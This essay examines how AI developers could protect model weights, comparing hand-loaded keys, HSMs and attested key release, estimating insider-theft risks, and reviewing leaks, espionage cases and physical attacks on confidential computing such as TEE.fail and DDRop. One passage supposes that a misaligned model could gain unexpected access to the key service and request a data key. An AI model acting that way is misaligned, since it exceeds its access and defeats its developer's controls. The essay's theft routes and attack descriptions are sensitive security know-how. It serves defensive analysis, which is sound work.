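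This advice is sensible, but "on-demand" doesn't specify who may make a request. DigiNotar's HSMs also worked on demand, and the intruder needed only access to a server that was allowed to send them requests. The agencies were writing for organisations that run someone else's models, such as a bank with a licensed model on its own servers. The model's developer probably has many more staff who need to work with the weights.

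The draft SL5 standard (version 0.1, March 2026) is stricter. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it for developers and assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft puts the most sensitive weights in "weight enclaves", groups of machines that run only approved, signed code. Each enclave is in a single building, inside a network with no outside connections. Several of the draft's requirements would affect a key loader.

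| Subject | Requirement in the SL5 draft |
|---|---|
| Sensitive commands | Two people authorise them, especially commands that involve the weights or the keys protecting them |
| Operations on weights | At least one of the two is a custodian with the highest level of vetting |
| Protected rooms | Two authorised people are present at all times, and vendors have a continuous escort |
| Equipment in those rooms | No wireless devices |
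| Accelerators (the chips that run the model) | Each has a hardware key store that its host computer cannot read |

The rule on protected rooms already requires two people to be present, so loading keys by hand adds less work than it otherwise would. The rule on commands is looser, because each company chooses which commands need two people and whether to enforce this with split knowledge or an approval workflow. Split knowledge is safer, because an administrator may be able to change the workflow.

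Thiergart and colleagues covered only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. A company could buy a key loader much faster, so the absence of loaders from the draft isn't evidence that they were rejected. Under the draft's design, enclaves in different buildings may not have a direct network connection, so large transfers between them have to travel on encrypted drives. The draft doesn't specify how a drive's key should reach the other building. A loader would suit this job well, because two custodians could carry the key in it on a different day from the drive. Sending the key with the drive would defeat the purpose of encryption.

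Recommendations don't show what companies actually do. The SL5 Task Force, the group behind the draft, says on its web page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that the best current practices of frontier AI organisations fall short of SL5. It expects them to still fall short when AI can automate AI research, unless something changes. This judgement is about security as a whole, so a company could fall short of SL5 and still protect its keys well.

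### Will the January 2027 standards cover keys?

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have promised the White House minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to monitor the alignment of models and ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House description quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The announced commitments don't cover who holds the keys to the weights.

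The two subjects overlap a little, because a model that gained unexpected access to a key service could request a data key much as a dishonest administrator could. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned models as a kind of insider. A company might therefore include its key service in the monitoring, though nothing announced so far requires this.

The companies also agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and an auditor could inspect key logs if the company included them in the audit. But the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company that wants an audited loader shouldn't wait for these standards to define the audit.

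### Does the equipment need to be military grade?

Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether commercial equipment validated to FIPS 140-3 Level 3 is good enough for SL5 or companies need NSA Type 1 equipment. FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for testing cryptographic modules, and Level 3 is the second highest of its four levels. The NSA certifies Type 1 equipment for protecting classified information, and only the government and its contractors can get it.

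The draft applies this choice only to the encryptors on links between buildings. It sets Level 3 as the minimum, calls for two encryptors in series, from different suppliers, and says Type 1 may be preferable if the government cooperates. For other equipment, presumably including the HSMs that hold weight keys, it defers to existing frameworks and each company's own policy.

The choice between Type 1 and Level 3 equipment would affect which loaders a company could use. Type 1 equipment normally comes with the military system of custody, so the company would probably need a COMSEC account and loaders like the SKL. That would take considerable government help, perhaps through something like the national programme for hardware, software, personnel and facilities that Nevo proposes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. With Level 3 equipment, the company could use a commercial loader, but a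 key that someone brings to the module by hand would have to enter it encrypted, over a trusted channel or in split parts.

The grade of the equipment is probably secondary against insiders, because neither kind of certification stops someone like Walker from misusing authorised access. Type 1 might matter more against a foreign state that looks for hidden flaws in commercial products. Using two suppliers is a partial substitute for Type 1. If an attacker had a 5% chance of knowing a usable flaw in each supplier's product, and the flaws were independent, the chance of getting through both would be 0.25%. For storage, a company could similarly split its root key between HSMs from two manufacturers.

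### Two ways to deliver a key

Suppose two custodians load a key by hand into an encryption unit that sits in front of the storage. A third person has already approved the load on a form that lists the key and the unit's serial number. One custodian takes the loader from its safe, and the other takes the ignition key from a different safe. They enter the room together, check the serial number, unlock the loader and transfer the key, preferably by benign fill so that it stays encrypted on the way. The unit then displays a check value, a short number calculated from the key, which the custodians compare with the value on the form. A match confirms that the right key has arrived without revealing it. They return the equipment to the two safes, and a reviewer later checks the loader's audit trail against the approval.

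The alternative is for a key service to release the key over the network after attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which code it is running. The details vary between products, but the exchange usually goes roughly like this:

1. As the machine starts, its hardware computes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each piece of software before running it.
2. The machine asks the key service for the data key, and the service replies with a random number that it will use only once.
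3. The hardware signs a statement containing the hashes, the random number and a new public key. The matching private key never leaves the hardware.
4. The service checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that the hashes are on a list of approved software. The random number proves that the statement is new and not a recording.
5. An HSM unwraps the data key, and the service encrypts it with the machine's new public key and records the release.
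6. The hardware decrypts the data key and uses it to decrypt the weights.

In the SL5 draft, the accelerator itself makes the statement and keeps the key. Before it decrypts anything, it must block its host computer from the memory it will use, so that even the host's administrator can't read the weights. This is a form of confidential computing, which means running a program in a hardware-isolated area that the machine's administrators are not meant to be able to read. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* also includes confidential computing, in the same category as cryptographic protection, so the idea isn't limited to the highest security level.

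A custodian can see where a machine is but not what software it is running. A key service can check the software but may have no information about the machine's location.

| Situation | Custodians load the key by hand | A service releases it after attestation |
|---|---|---|
| The right machine is running altered software | They would probably load the key | The service refuses, if the hashes reveal the change |
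| A genuine chip is in the wrong building | They would notice | The service releases the key, unless it checks the chip against an inventory |
| The machine restarts at 3 a.m. | It waits for two people | It has the key within seconds |
| Someone has to be trusted with | The loader and its ignition key | The list of approved software |

The list of approved software deserves as much protection as a loader, because anyone who can add an entry can have the key released to a program that copies it out. Every step of the exchange would still work as designed. Changes to the list are therefore a good candidate for the two-person authorisation in the SL5 draft.

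### Why people can't load every machine

Most servers have no fill port, so a company would have to add suitable equipment to each one before it could load keys by hand. A cluster of 10,000 accelerators, with eight in each host computer, has 1,250 hosts. If each host took three minutes, loading them all once would take 62.5 hours, or 125 hours of staff time because two people have to be present.

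Three minutes per host is optimistic, given that the SKL alone takes minutes to start. At ten minutes per host, the load would take about 208 hours. If the whole cluster had stopped and a training run needed every host before it could resume, even the 62.5 hours at three minutes per host would cost $1.25 million in idle time, at an illustrative $2 per accelerator per hour.

Ten pairs of custodians working at once could finish in 6.25 hours, but the company would have to trust 20 people instead of two. If each person is 98% likely to be trustworthy, as Nevo assumes for illustration, the chance that both members of a single pair are dishonest is 0.04%. With ten fixed pairs, the chance that at least one pair has two dishonest members rises to 0.4%.

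The risk rises if the pairs change. The official US catalogue of security controls, on which the SL5 draft builds, suggests rotating such duties to make collusion harder. Rotation gives two people less time to build the trust a conspiracy needs, but it also means that any two dishonest custodians among the 20 will eventually work together. The chance that there are at least two is about 6%. For a group this large, fixed pairs of people who don't know each other well may be safer, although they will soon get to know each other by working together.

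Restarts are an even bigger problem than the first load. An ordinary host loses the keys in its memory when it restarts. If each host restarts once every 30 days on average, the cluster will have about 42 restarts a day, or one every 35 minutes. Reloading the keys would take only about two hours a day in total, but a host could restart at any time, so two custodians would have to be on duty around the clock. A training run that uses every host might also stall at each restart. If the custodians took 20 minutes to arrive and reload the keys, the delays could add up to 14 hours a day.

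The company could keep spare hosts running with the key already loaded, which would remove most of these delays. But staff under this pressure would look for shortcuts, such as storing the key on the host's own disk. A company that insisted on loading the key by hand on every host could easily end up with weaker protection than one that automated the job from the start.

### A root key in a few HSMs

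The obvious compromise is to load a root key by hand into a few HSMs and automate everything below it. If the company has four HSMs and allows a generous 15 minutes for each, a load takes two people one hour. Replacing the root key every quarter would therefore take eight hours of staff time a year. Loading all the hosts by hand every quarter would take 500 hours, and reloading them after restarts would take many more. The HSMs could also keep up with demand. Even if all 10,000 accelerators made separate requests after a complete shutdown, one HSM handling only 100 requests a second could serve them in 100 seconds.

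But a company with a single HSM would have no use for a loader. The HSM can generate its root key internally, which is safer than having two people carry a key to it, however carefully.

Keeping the root key in a single HSM is risky. If the HSM breaks and there is no copy of the root key, every data key wrapped under it becomes useless, and so do the encrypted backups of the weights. Even a temporary fault would be disruptive. An HSM that works 99% of the time is out of action for about 88 hours a year. Two such HSMs would both be out for only about 53 minutes a year if their faults are independent, which they wouldn't be if both shared a power supply.

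The loader's job is therefore to copy a root key from one HSM to another, whether that is a second unit, a replacement, or a unit in a new data centre. Postbank's master key leaked during such a move. These copies are rare, so the company can plan each one and have someone check it against an approval.

Smartcards could do much of what a loader does. If several custodians each carried one share of the root key to the new HSM, no single object would contain the whole key, which is an advantage over a loader. But simple cards may keep no useful record of where people have used them, while a good loader has an audit trail and a way to erase its keys quickly. If the company already runs a well-documented ceremony with smartcards, I expect a loader would add little. A loader makes more sense where several sites need keys regularly.

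Either way, a loader controls only how the root key gets into the HSM, not which requests the HSM answers afterwards. In this example, the loader's audit trail would have 16 entries a year, for four HSMs loaded four times each. The key service would release the data key about 15,000 times a year, even if each host asked only once per restart. An auditor could inspect the loader, find all 16 entries in order, and still know almost nothing about whether any of those releases went to the wrong program.

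The company needs a separate audit for the key service. Thiergart and colleagues call for continuous checking of attestations, with logs that reveal any tampering. A reviewer could compare these logs with the record of host restarts, and a key release to a host that had not restarted for a week would be worth investigating. Once the data key reaches the accelerator, the safety of the decrypted weights depends on confidential computing and limits on output, which no loader can strengthen.

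### Is an offline channel worth the trouble?

The best argument for loading the root key by hand is that a remote attacker can't plug a loader into an HSM. This helps even if the key service remains online, because stealing the root key is worse than misusing the service. Each misuse leaves a record, and the company can shut the service down. A thief with the root key and copies of the encrypted files can decrypt them elsewhere without sending the company any requests.

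Hand loading also reduces the company's dependence on public-key cryptography. Attested release relies on it twice, once for the hardware's signature and once for encrypting the data key on its way to the machine. Someone who broke the signature method could forge a statement from an approved machine, and someone who broke the encryption method could recover data keys from traffic recorded years earlier. A symmetric key, which is the same at both ends, avoids both risks if people carry it by hand. Even the best known quantum search would need about 2<sup>128</sup> steps to find a 256-bit key.

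In December 2026, the White House said that recent discoveries about cryptography by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as The Jerusalem Post reported. That is no reason to abandon attestation now. It is less reassuring about recorded traffic, because an attacker could decrypt it several years from now, when a model that could do serious harm may still be worth stealing. The loader also protects against this only if it gets its own key by a symmetric route. If that key was sent encrypted under someone's public key, as keys are when one Army account sends them to another, the same weakness exists at an earlier step.

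The main drawback of an offline channel is slow recovery when something breaks. If an HSM fails at night, two custodians may have to travel to the site, find the right loader and remember a procedure they last used months ago. At $2 per accelerator per hour, a three-hour wait for the whole cluster would cost $60,000. That is tolerable once a year, but a faulty loader or a missing ignition key could stretch the wait to several days, so the company needs a second loader, trained substitutes and regular practice. It should also choose HSMs that keep their root key through a power cut, because otherwise every electrical fault will require a visit.

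I think the offline channel is worth using for the root key despite these drawbacks, because the key is rarely loaded and its theft would be very damaging. Automated release is the only practical choice for the data keys below it in a large cluster.

Some of the benefit of hand loading could also extend to the hosts themselves. Custodians could load each host with its own symmetric key-encryption key when it is installed, and protected hardware would keep that key through restarts. The key service could then send data keys over the network encrypted under that key, much as a military radio receives later keys over the air. Recorded traffic would no longer be vulnerable to a break in public-key cryptography. The host would still have to prove what software it was running, and that check usually relies on public-key signatures, so forged software would remain a risk. The 62.5 hours of loading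 would happen only once, mostly while technicians were installing the hosts anyway. If the company replaced 5% of its hosts each year, custodians would need roughly three hours a year to load the 63 or so new ones.

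## Which insiders would separating loader, storage and operational system stop?

Separating the key loader, the storage and the operational system would stop a lone key custodian or storage administrator from stealing a model. It would do almost nothing to stop researchers and cluster administrators who can read the decrypted weights as part of their jobs. An AI company probably has many more researchers than custodians, so separation on its own removes only a small part of the insider risk. It becomes much more useful once the company lets fewer people read the weights directly.

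### What a thief needs

A thief can steal a model with a key (*K*) and the encrypted file (*F*), with the decrypted weights (*W*), or with the power to order the system to decrypt the weights and export them (*D*). Theft is therefore possible if someone has:

(*K* and *F*) or *W* or *D*

Insiders who work together have everything that any of them has. If a custodian has *K* and a storage administrator has *F*, they can steal the model together but not alone.

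Separating the loader, storage and operational system keeps *K* and *F* with different people. It has no effect on *W*, and it affects *D* only if the company also divides the power to give orders.

Suppose a company loads its root key into a few HSMs by hand and automates the keys below it. Unlocking the loader takes two custodians, who have no accounts on any other system. Storage administrators manage the encrypted weights, the backups and the wrapped data keys, but they can't ask the key service to unwrap anything. Cluster administrators run the key service and the machines that run the model, but they can't open the loader or reach the backups.

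The operational system is the weak point. It needs both the file and the key to run the model, so no arrangement of safes and accounts can keep the two apart there.

### What each insider could reach

The table compares this company with one that has a small team, shared administrator accounts and keys that custodians can read.

| Insider | Reach without separation | Reach with separation | Whom they would need to recruit |
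|---|---|---|---|
| Key custodian | A readable key and, through a shared account, the encrypted weights | A loader of encrypted keys that takes two people to unlock | A second custodian and a storage administrator |
| Storage administrator | The encrypted weights, the wrapped data key and permission to unwrap it | The encrypted weights and the wrapped data key | Two custodians, or one cluster administrator |
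| Cluster administrator | Decrypted weights in the machines' memory | The same | Nobody, unless the hardware hides the weights |
| Researcher with access to weights | Decrypted weights | The same | Nobody |
| Maintainer or vendor of the loader | Readable keys in the equipment they service | The loader's hardware and software, and any key it can decrypt | A storage administrator |
| Auditor | Logs, and often broad access to the systems that produce them | Copies of the logs | Whoever can carry out the theft |

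Separation makes the biggest difference to the custodian, who could previously act alone and now needs two accomplices. Finding them is risky because a colleague may report the approach. Suppose, using invented figures, that each colleague has a 10% chance of agreeing and a 50% chance of reporting the thief, and otherwise does nothing. The chance of finding one willing accomplice before anyone reports the thief is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or one in six, and the chance of finding two is one in 36. A thief who knows colleagues well will do better. A foreign intelligence service also has an advantage, because it can approach each person separately, and someone who reports the approach exposes only the recruiter.

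What a storage administrator can obtain depends mostly on one permission. An administrator who can ask the key service to unwrap the data key has both *K* and *F*. Removing that permission costs almost nothing and doesn't require a loader, so a company still deciding whether to buy one should do this first.

Researchers are harder to guard against because many of them do need the model. But RAND points out that most uses of weights don't require flexible access to the whole file, so an interface that resists copying would often be enough. The SL5 draft tries to reduce direct access in a similar way. Thiergart and colleagues would place training, fine-tuning, running the model and studying its internal workings inside the weight enclaves, and move experiments conducted by AI models to a less sensitive part of the network. Some researchers would still work inside the enclaves, and a loader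 would not stop them from misusing that access.

A hidden flaw in a vendor's loader could expose the keys of every customer that bought it, and customers' monitoring doesn't cover the vendor's staff. But those staff normally have no access to the encrypted weights, so they can't use the flaw to obtain the weights without help from someone who does. If the same vendor also services the storage, the company has unknowingly lost the separation between loader and storage.

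An auditor can't steal the model from copies of the logs, but could be very useful to someone else trying to steal it. The auditor knows which entries nobody queries and when the next review is due, and can choose to overlook something.

The table omits senior managers, although some of them may have the easiest route. A manager with the authority to send a model to a business partner has the power *D*. The weights could go to the wrong place even if custodians, storage staff and cluster administrators all did their jobs correctly and honestly. Two-person rules don't protect the weights if both people are following the same instruction. The company needs someone outside that manager's chain of command to approve both the export and its destination.

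### How much of the risk does separation remove?

The answer depends on how many people are in each role. Suppose a company has 50 researchers with direct access to the weights (the number RAND's SL3 benchmark allows), six cluster administrators, five storage administrators and four custodians. Suppose also that each person has a 2% chance of being willing to steal the model, as in Nevo's illustration, independently of the others.

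| Arrangement | People who could steal alone | Chance that at least one would |
|---|---|---|
| 50 researchers, no separation | 65 | 73% |
| 50 researchers, with separation | 56 | 68% |
| 5 researchers, no separation | 20 | 33% |
| 5 researchers, with separation | 11 | 20% |
| 5 researchers, with separation, and cluster administrators unable to read the weights | 5 | 10% |

With 50 researchers, separation reduces the risk by about five percentage points. With five researchers, the risk starts much lower, and separation reduces it by 13 points. Cutting the number of researchers from 50 to five reduces the risk far more than separation does in either case.

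The 2% is illustrative, but any figure would put the results in the same order. The calculation leaves out vendors, auditors and managers, as well as the much smaller risk that custodians and storage staff conspire. It also assumes that researchers and custodians are equally likely to steal. If a foreign state particularly wants the key, it may concentrate on the four custodians, and separation would then be worth more than the table suggests.

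### What has to be true for separation to work

The figures above hold only if the three parts are actually separate. The keys must stay encrypted ("black") in the loader, nobody may administer more than one part, no backup or recovery path may bypass the loader, and someone independent must read the logs.

If the loader can release a red (readable) key, requiring two people to unlock the loader doesn't stop someone from recording the key as it leaves. The root key and the key that encrypts it also have to travel separately, so a company with four custodians should assign a different pair to each delivery. A theft by custodians would then require all four of them, as well as someone with the file.

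Keeping administrators apart is difficult because most companies manage accounts and permissions in a single system. Whoever runs that system might be able to make themselves a storage administrator and then a key service administrator. Changing a permission can't open the safe that holds the loader, but the key service relies on accounts. Any change to the list of people who can use the key service should therefore need a second approver from outside the team that runs the accounts.

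Someone who moves from storage to a custodian role may have kept a backup, even if their current permissions are correct. Thiergart and colleagues include restrictions on custodians after they leave a company. A company could apply the same idea to internal moves by replacing the data key before a former storage administrator becomes a custodian, and by never giving that person access to the old key.

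The condition about backup and recovery paths is probably the most likely of the four to fail. A large training run saves copies of the unfinished model so that it can resume after a fault, and other teams may make copies for testing or for a second data centre. Each copy needs the same protection. Suppose there are ten copies and each independently has a 95% chance of being encrypted only under keys that depend on the loader. There is then about a 40% chance that at least one copy bypasses the loader.

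There can also be ways around the controls on the keys. Postbank's master key leaked through a printer, and at DigiNotar an intruder used keys that staff had apparently left active for convenience. An AI company might keep an emergency copy of its root key in a safe that a single manager can open. Emergency copies are necessary, but opening one should require at least as many people as using the loader.

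An independent log reviewer can help stop thefts that take several steps, even though the reviewer doesn't take away anyone's access. For example, a storage administrator might copy a backup in spring and wait until autumn for a custodian to supply the key. The reviewer may notice the copy in time to prevent the custodian from supplying the key. One person has to see the logs of both the loader and the storage, but that person should not be able to change either system.

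A company that meets all four conditions still depends on the people it chooses. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of vetting, from basic checks to interviews with the candidate and with references. They describe this as the closest a private company can feasibly come to government clearance, and they leave open whether it is strong enough. Separation partly makes up for weak vetting of custodians, because several bad choices have to coincide before anyone can steal the model, but it does not make up for weak vetting of researchers.

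### Would a loader have mattered in the LLaMA and Mistral leaks?

RAND's count of one or two leaked frontier models refers to Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the weights for anyone to download. Nobody has publicly identified that person, who presumably had an approved copy or got one from someone who did.

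In January 2024, a compressed version of a Mistral model appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access, and said the copy carried a watermark. A watermark can help a company identify who leaked a model, but it can't undo the leak.

No decryption key appears to have been involved in either leak. Meta and Mistral had given people usable weights, the access called *W* above. A loader at either company would not have prevented the leak, however well it was guarded.

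A developer could send a customer encrypted weights that run only inside protected hardware, so that the customer's staff can use the model but not copy it. The hardware would provide the protection, and a network key service could deliver the key to it just as well as a loader could. This arrangement would have suited LLaMA poorly, since Meta wanted researchers to study the weights.

### What did Linwei Ding take from Google?

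Ding, a software engineer, took documents rather than weights. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) describes trial evidence that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. He downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned. The Department of Justice announced his arrest in March 2024, about 22 months after the uploads began.

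According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), prosecutors said the information concerned the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The trade-secret convictions stand, but in August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government.

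Ding was sentenced to 11 months and 29 days in prison, above the guideline range of zero to six months but far below Jerry Whitworth's 365 years, according to Rosen (2026) in *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales*. In October, the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to Ding, including a company he founded. He is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

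No public account of Ding's case mentions a decryption key. He had readable documents, so a loader for weight keys would not have stopped him.

Limits on how much data can leave a server work well for weights, but would not have helped much here either. At about 3 KB of text per page, 2,000 pages come to 6 MB, which could leave in 15 hours under RAND's suggested limit of 400 KB an hour. Diagrams would make the files larger, but not by enough to change the conclusion. For research methods, which are similarly compact, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, so that each person knows only part of the whole. This is the same principle as separating keys from files, but it is much harder to apply to ideas because researchers need to discuss them.

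### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

The allegations in the OpenAI case are unproven. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises a complaint against an engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025. On about 30 September 2026, staff found an audio recorder plugged into a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. The engineer had no authority to enter the room or attend meetings there. The charge is intercepting spoken communications, not stealing trade secrets.

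OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). On the public evidence, no decryption key was involved, so a loader would have made no difference.

The case was still open in early December. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that a magistrate judge granted bail of $1 million on 24 November, citing insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government. The defence said in a motion that prosecutors had found no new evidence of trade-secret theft, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting. Prosecutors replied that nobody should presume their investigation was complete. They have since asked a judge to revoke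 the engineer's release, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* lists the hearing for 3 December.

The incident is still relevant to key-loading rooms because, according to ABC News, the conference room had no camera when the recorder was installed. Someone who can enter a loading room unobserved between loads might tamper with the equipment that receives the key, and two careful custodians might not notice. A company therefore has to guard the room all year, even if it loads keys only four times.

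Both engineers reportedly had outside offers of AI work. Reuters says that Ding began stealing while an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him. In the OpenAI case, prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit the engineer to an AI venture, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026). Prosecutors have not said what they think the recordings were for, and the defence says he planned to return to California after a family visit to Saudi Arabia. Financial checks might have caught John Walker, but they are less likely to flag a well-paid engineer. Job offers are also a poor warning sign, because good AI engineers often get them and hardly any steal.

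### How much do four cases prove?

No decryption key is known to have mattered in any of the four cases, which suggests that insiders have had easier ways to get what they wanted. But this is weak evidence, because weights left the developer's control in only two of the four. Even if half of all insider thefts of weights involved a key, there would be a one-in-four chance that neither of those two did.

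The public cases are also the easiest to notice. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became known because someone posted the weights, and OpenAI found a physical device. A custodian who sold a key to a foreign state would try to leave no evidence, and the state would have good reason to keep the sale secret, as Walker's customers did for 17 years.

Separation could matter much more as companies improve their other defenses. Someone who can copy the decrypted weights has no reason to steal a key, but if a company limits what researchers can copy and hides the weights from its cluster administrators, the key becomes the easiest remaining target. A loader is therefore a reasonable purchase only after a company has dealt with the easier ways to steal the weights.

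### Replacing a key does not recall the weights

Military key custody developed to protect communications, where replacing a stolen key protects later messages. Suppose a radio network sends equally valuable messages every day for a year, and on the first day someone steals a key meant to last all year. If the army notices and replaces the key after 90 days, it still protects about 75% of the year's traffic. If the thief instead had the key to an AI model and a copy of the encrypted file, replacing the key after 90 days would protect none of that model.

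Weights are more like messages an enemy has already recorded, since a new key doesn't protect those either. But a model loses its value over months or years, whereas a ship's position may be worthless within days.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give a figure that helps to estimate how fast. For language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If the price of computing stays the same, the cost of matching a model after *t* months is:

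*C*(*t*) = *C*(0) × 2<sup>−*t*/8</sup>

A model that cost $200 million to train would cost about $141 million to match after four months, $100 million after eight and $25 million after two years. A thief who waits two years to use a stolen copy therefore loses most of the saving in training costs. Methods may be improving faster now, which would shorten the copy's commercial life. These figures cover only the saving in training costs, not the copy's value for misuse.

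Detecting a theft late can still help, because the thief may come back. Suppose a company replaces its best model every six months, and an undetected insider would steal each one for three years. Catching the insider after the first theft protects the other five models, which are most of what a rival trying to keep up with the frontier would want. Detection comes too late if the thief needs only one dangerous model. Logs and inventories therefore protect better against persistent commercial espionage than against a single theft for misuse.

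Replacing keys also helps if a thief has only the encrypted weights or only the key. Suppose a storage administrator sells an encrypted backup in January. In March, the company encrypts the weights under a new data key and destroys the old one, along with any key that could unwrap a stolen copy of it. If the buyer recruits a custodian in June, that custodian will have no key that can decrypt the backup, even if the company never learned of the theft.

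This works only if the company destroys the old keys. Many organisations keep them in case they need to read an old backup, and an archive of old keys is what the buyer needs. Before destroying the old keys, the company should use the new key to re-encrypt every backup it wants to keep. This is not a great burden, since re-encrypting a terabyte at 1 GB per second takes about 17 minutes.

The military replaces keys mainly to limit how much traffic one stolen key exposes. For model weights, the main benefit is to limit how long someone with a stolen file has to get the matching key. Replacing and destroying the keys every quarter would give the buyer of a stolen backup at most three months to find a willing custodian, instead of the whole useful life of the model. It would not stop a buyer who already has the key, because decrypting the file takes only minutes.

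## What stays exposed once the key is loaded?

A key loader protects a key until a machine uses it to decrypt the weights. After that, a thief can ignore the key and copy the weights from the machine's memory. Modern hardware can hide that memory from most administrators, but not from the program that runs the model. In 2025 and 2026, researchers broke this protection several times with cheap devices that a technician could install. A company therefore also has to control what code runs beside the weights, who can touch the servers, and how much data can leave the building.

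### Where the readable weights sit

To produce each token of an answer, a model multiplies numbers derived from the user's text by its weights. Ordinary processors need the decrypted weights to do this. Cryptographers can calculate with encrypted numbers, but their methods are far too slow for a large model.

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that when a service starts, the server copies the weights into the main memory of its accelerators, where they stay for as long as the service runs. The accelerators read the weights repeatedly but never change them, so a thief who can reach that memory may have weeks to copy it and can return for any parts missed the first time. Software also tends to store weights in large continuous blocks and read them in a predictable order, so a raw copy of the memory is enough to reconstruct the model.

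Jain and colleagues propose shuffling the weights in memory so that a raw copy makes less sense. They aim to make theft harder, not impossible, and they assume the server's operating system is trustworthy. Their method would therefore do little against a company's cluster administrators, who control that operating system.

How easily an administrator can take weights depends on the hardware. In *TESSERA*, Naskar (2026) tested a small device in which the main processor and the AI chip share memory, and recovered every weight of three small models using ordinary administrator rights, without exploiting a security flaw. Data-centre accelerators have their own memory, which makes copying less direct. But without special protection, an administrator can still change the software that runs the model, and that software can read everything.

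### What confidential computing hides

Confidential computing is meant to keep such administrators out. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on recent NVIDIA accelerators. The model runs in a virtual machine, and the main processor encrypts that machine's memory with keys that the host's software never holds. The links between the processor and the accelerators, and among the accelerators, are also encrypted. The accelerator releases the keys for a session only after attestation succeeds.

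The same paper also counts the weights as protected in the accelerator's memory, but by a different means. According to Jain and colleagues, the hardware controls which code may read that memory but does not encrypt its contents. Someone who got around the access control could therefore read the weights without a key.

Jain and colleagues think that encrypting this memory would slow the accelerator too much, because it reads the weights constantly. That may not always be true. Naskar has designed a chip for small devices that would keep the weights encrypted in main memory and decrypt them only as they enter the processor. This is projected to take up 1.6% of memory bandwidth. But nobody has manufactured the chip, the projection is an idealised upper limit, and a data-centre accelerator reads its memory more than a hundred times faster than this chip would.

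If confidential computing works as designed, a cluster administrator can start, stop or delete the machine running the model but can't read the weights inside it. With this protection, the chance that someone acting alone could steal the model fell from 20% to 10% in the earlier example of a company with five researchers.

The key-loading device does not protect the weights from code that the company has approved. The program that runs the model has to read the weights, so an engineer who got an export function past the reviewers could have the program send the weights out, and attestation would still succeed.

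Outsiders also find it hard to check whether the hardware works as claimed. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct how NVIDIA's system works and found proprietary components, undocumented functions and complicated exchanges between processor and accelerator. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that even the most advanced systems of this type depend on dozens of components, and that a compromise of any one can expose the weights. If 30 such components each had an independent 1% chance of an exploitable flaw, the chance of at least one such flaw would be about 26%.

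Cost is another obstacle. Jain and colleagues put the added delay at roughly 10–20% and say that most models run without this protection. At the illustrative $2 per accelerator per hour used earlier, a cluster of 10,000 accelerators that lost the same share of its output would lose $18 million to $35 million a year. In the earlier example, loading a root key by hand took only eight hours of staff time a year. Companies may therefore improve their key custody first, even where the weights in memory are the easier target.

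### Attacks by someone who can touch the server

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on confidential computing, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. SecurityWeek reports that Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on servers with an older type of memory, while TEE.fail also worked on the current type. TEE.fail came from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes an account that describes TEE.fail as a cheap, simple attack that takes three minutes, although the attacker must also control the server's operating system.

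TEE.fail describes attacks on Intel and AMD processors that also affect NVIDIA's accelerators, because NVIDIA's system relies on the processor's attestation of the machine. According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers extracted secret attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines, and used them to run AI workloads without any of the protection. For a company that releases keys after attestation, this is worse than exposing one machine's memory, because its key service could send the data key to an unprotected computer and record the release as normal.

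The following September, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described a device built from $159 of parts that takes one brief visit to install. The attacker must again control the server's software. On Intel systems in their default setting, the researchers, from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, read the memory of a protected virtual machine. They also made their own machine pass attestation as a trusted one. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls it the first attack of its kind to break the integrity of an up-to-date Intel system, whereas earlier ones could only read data.

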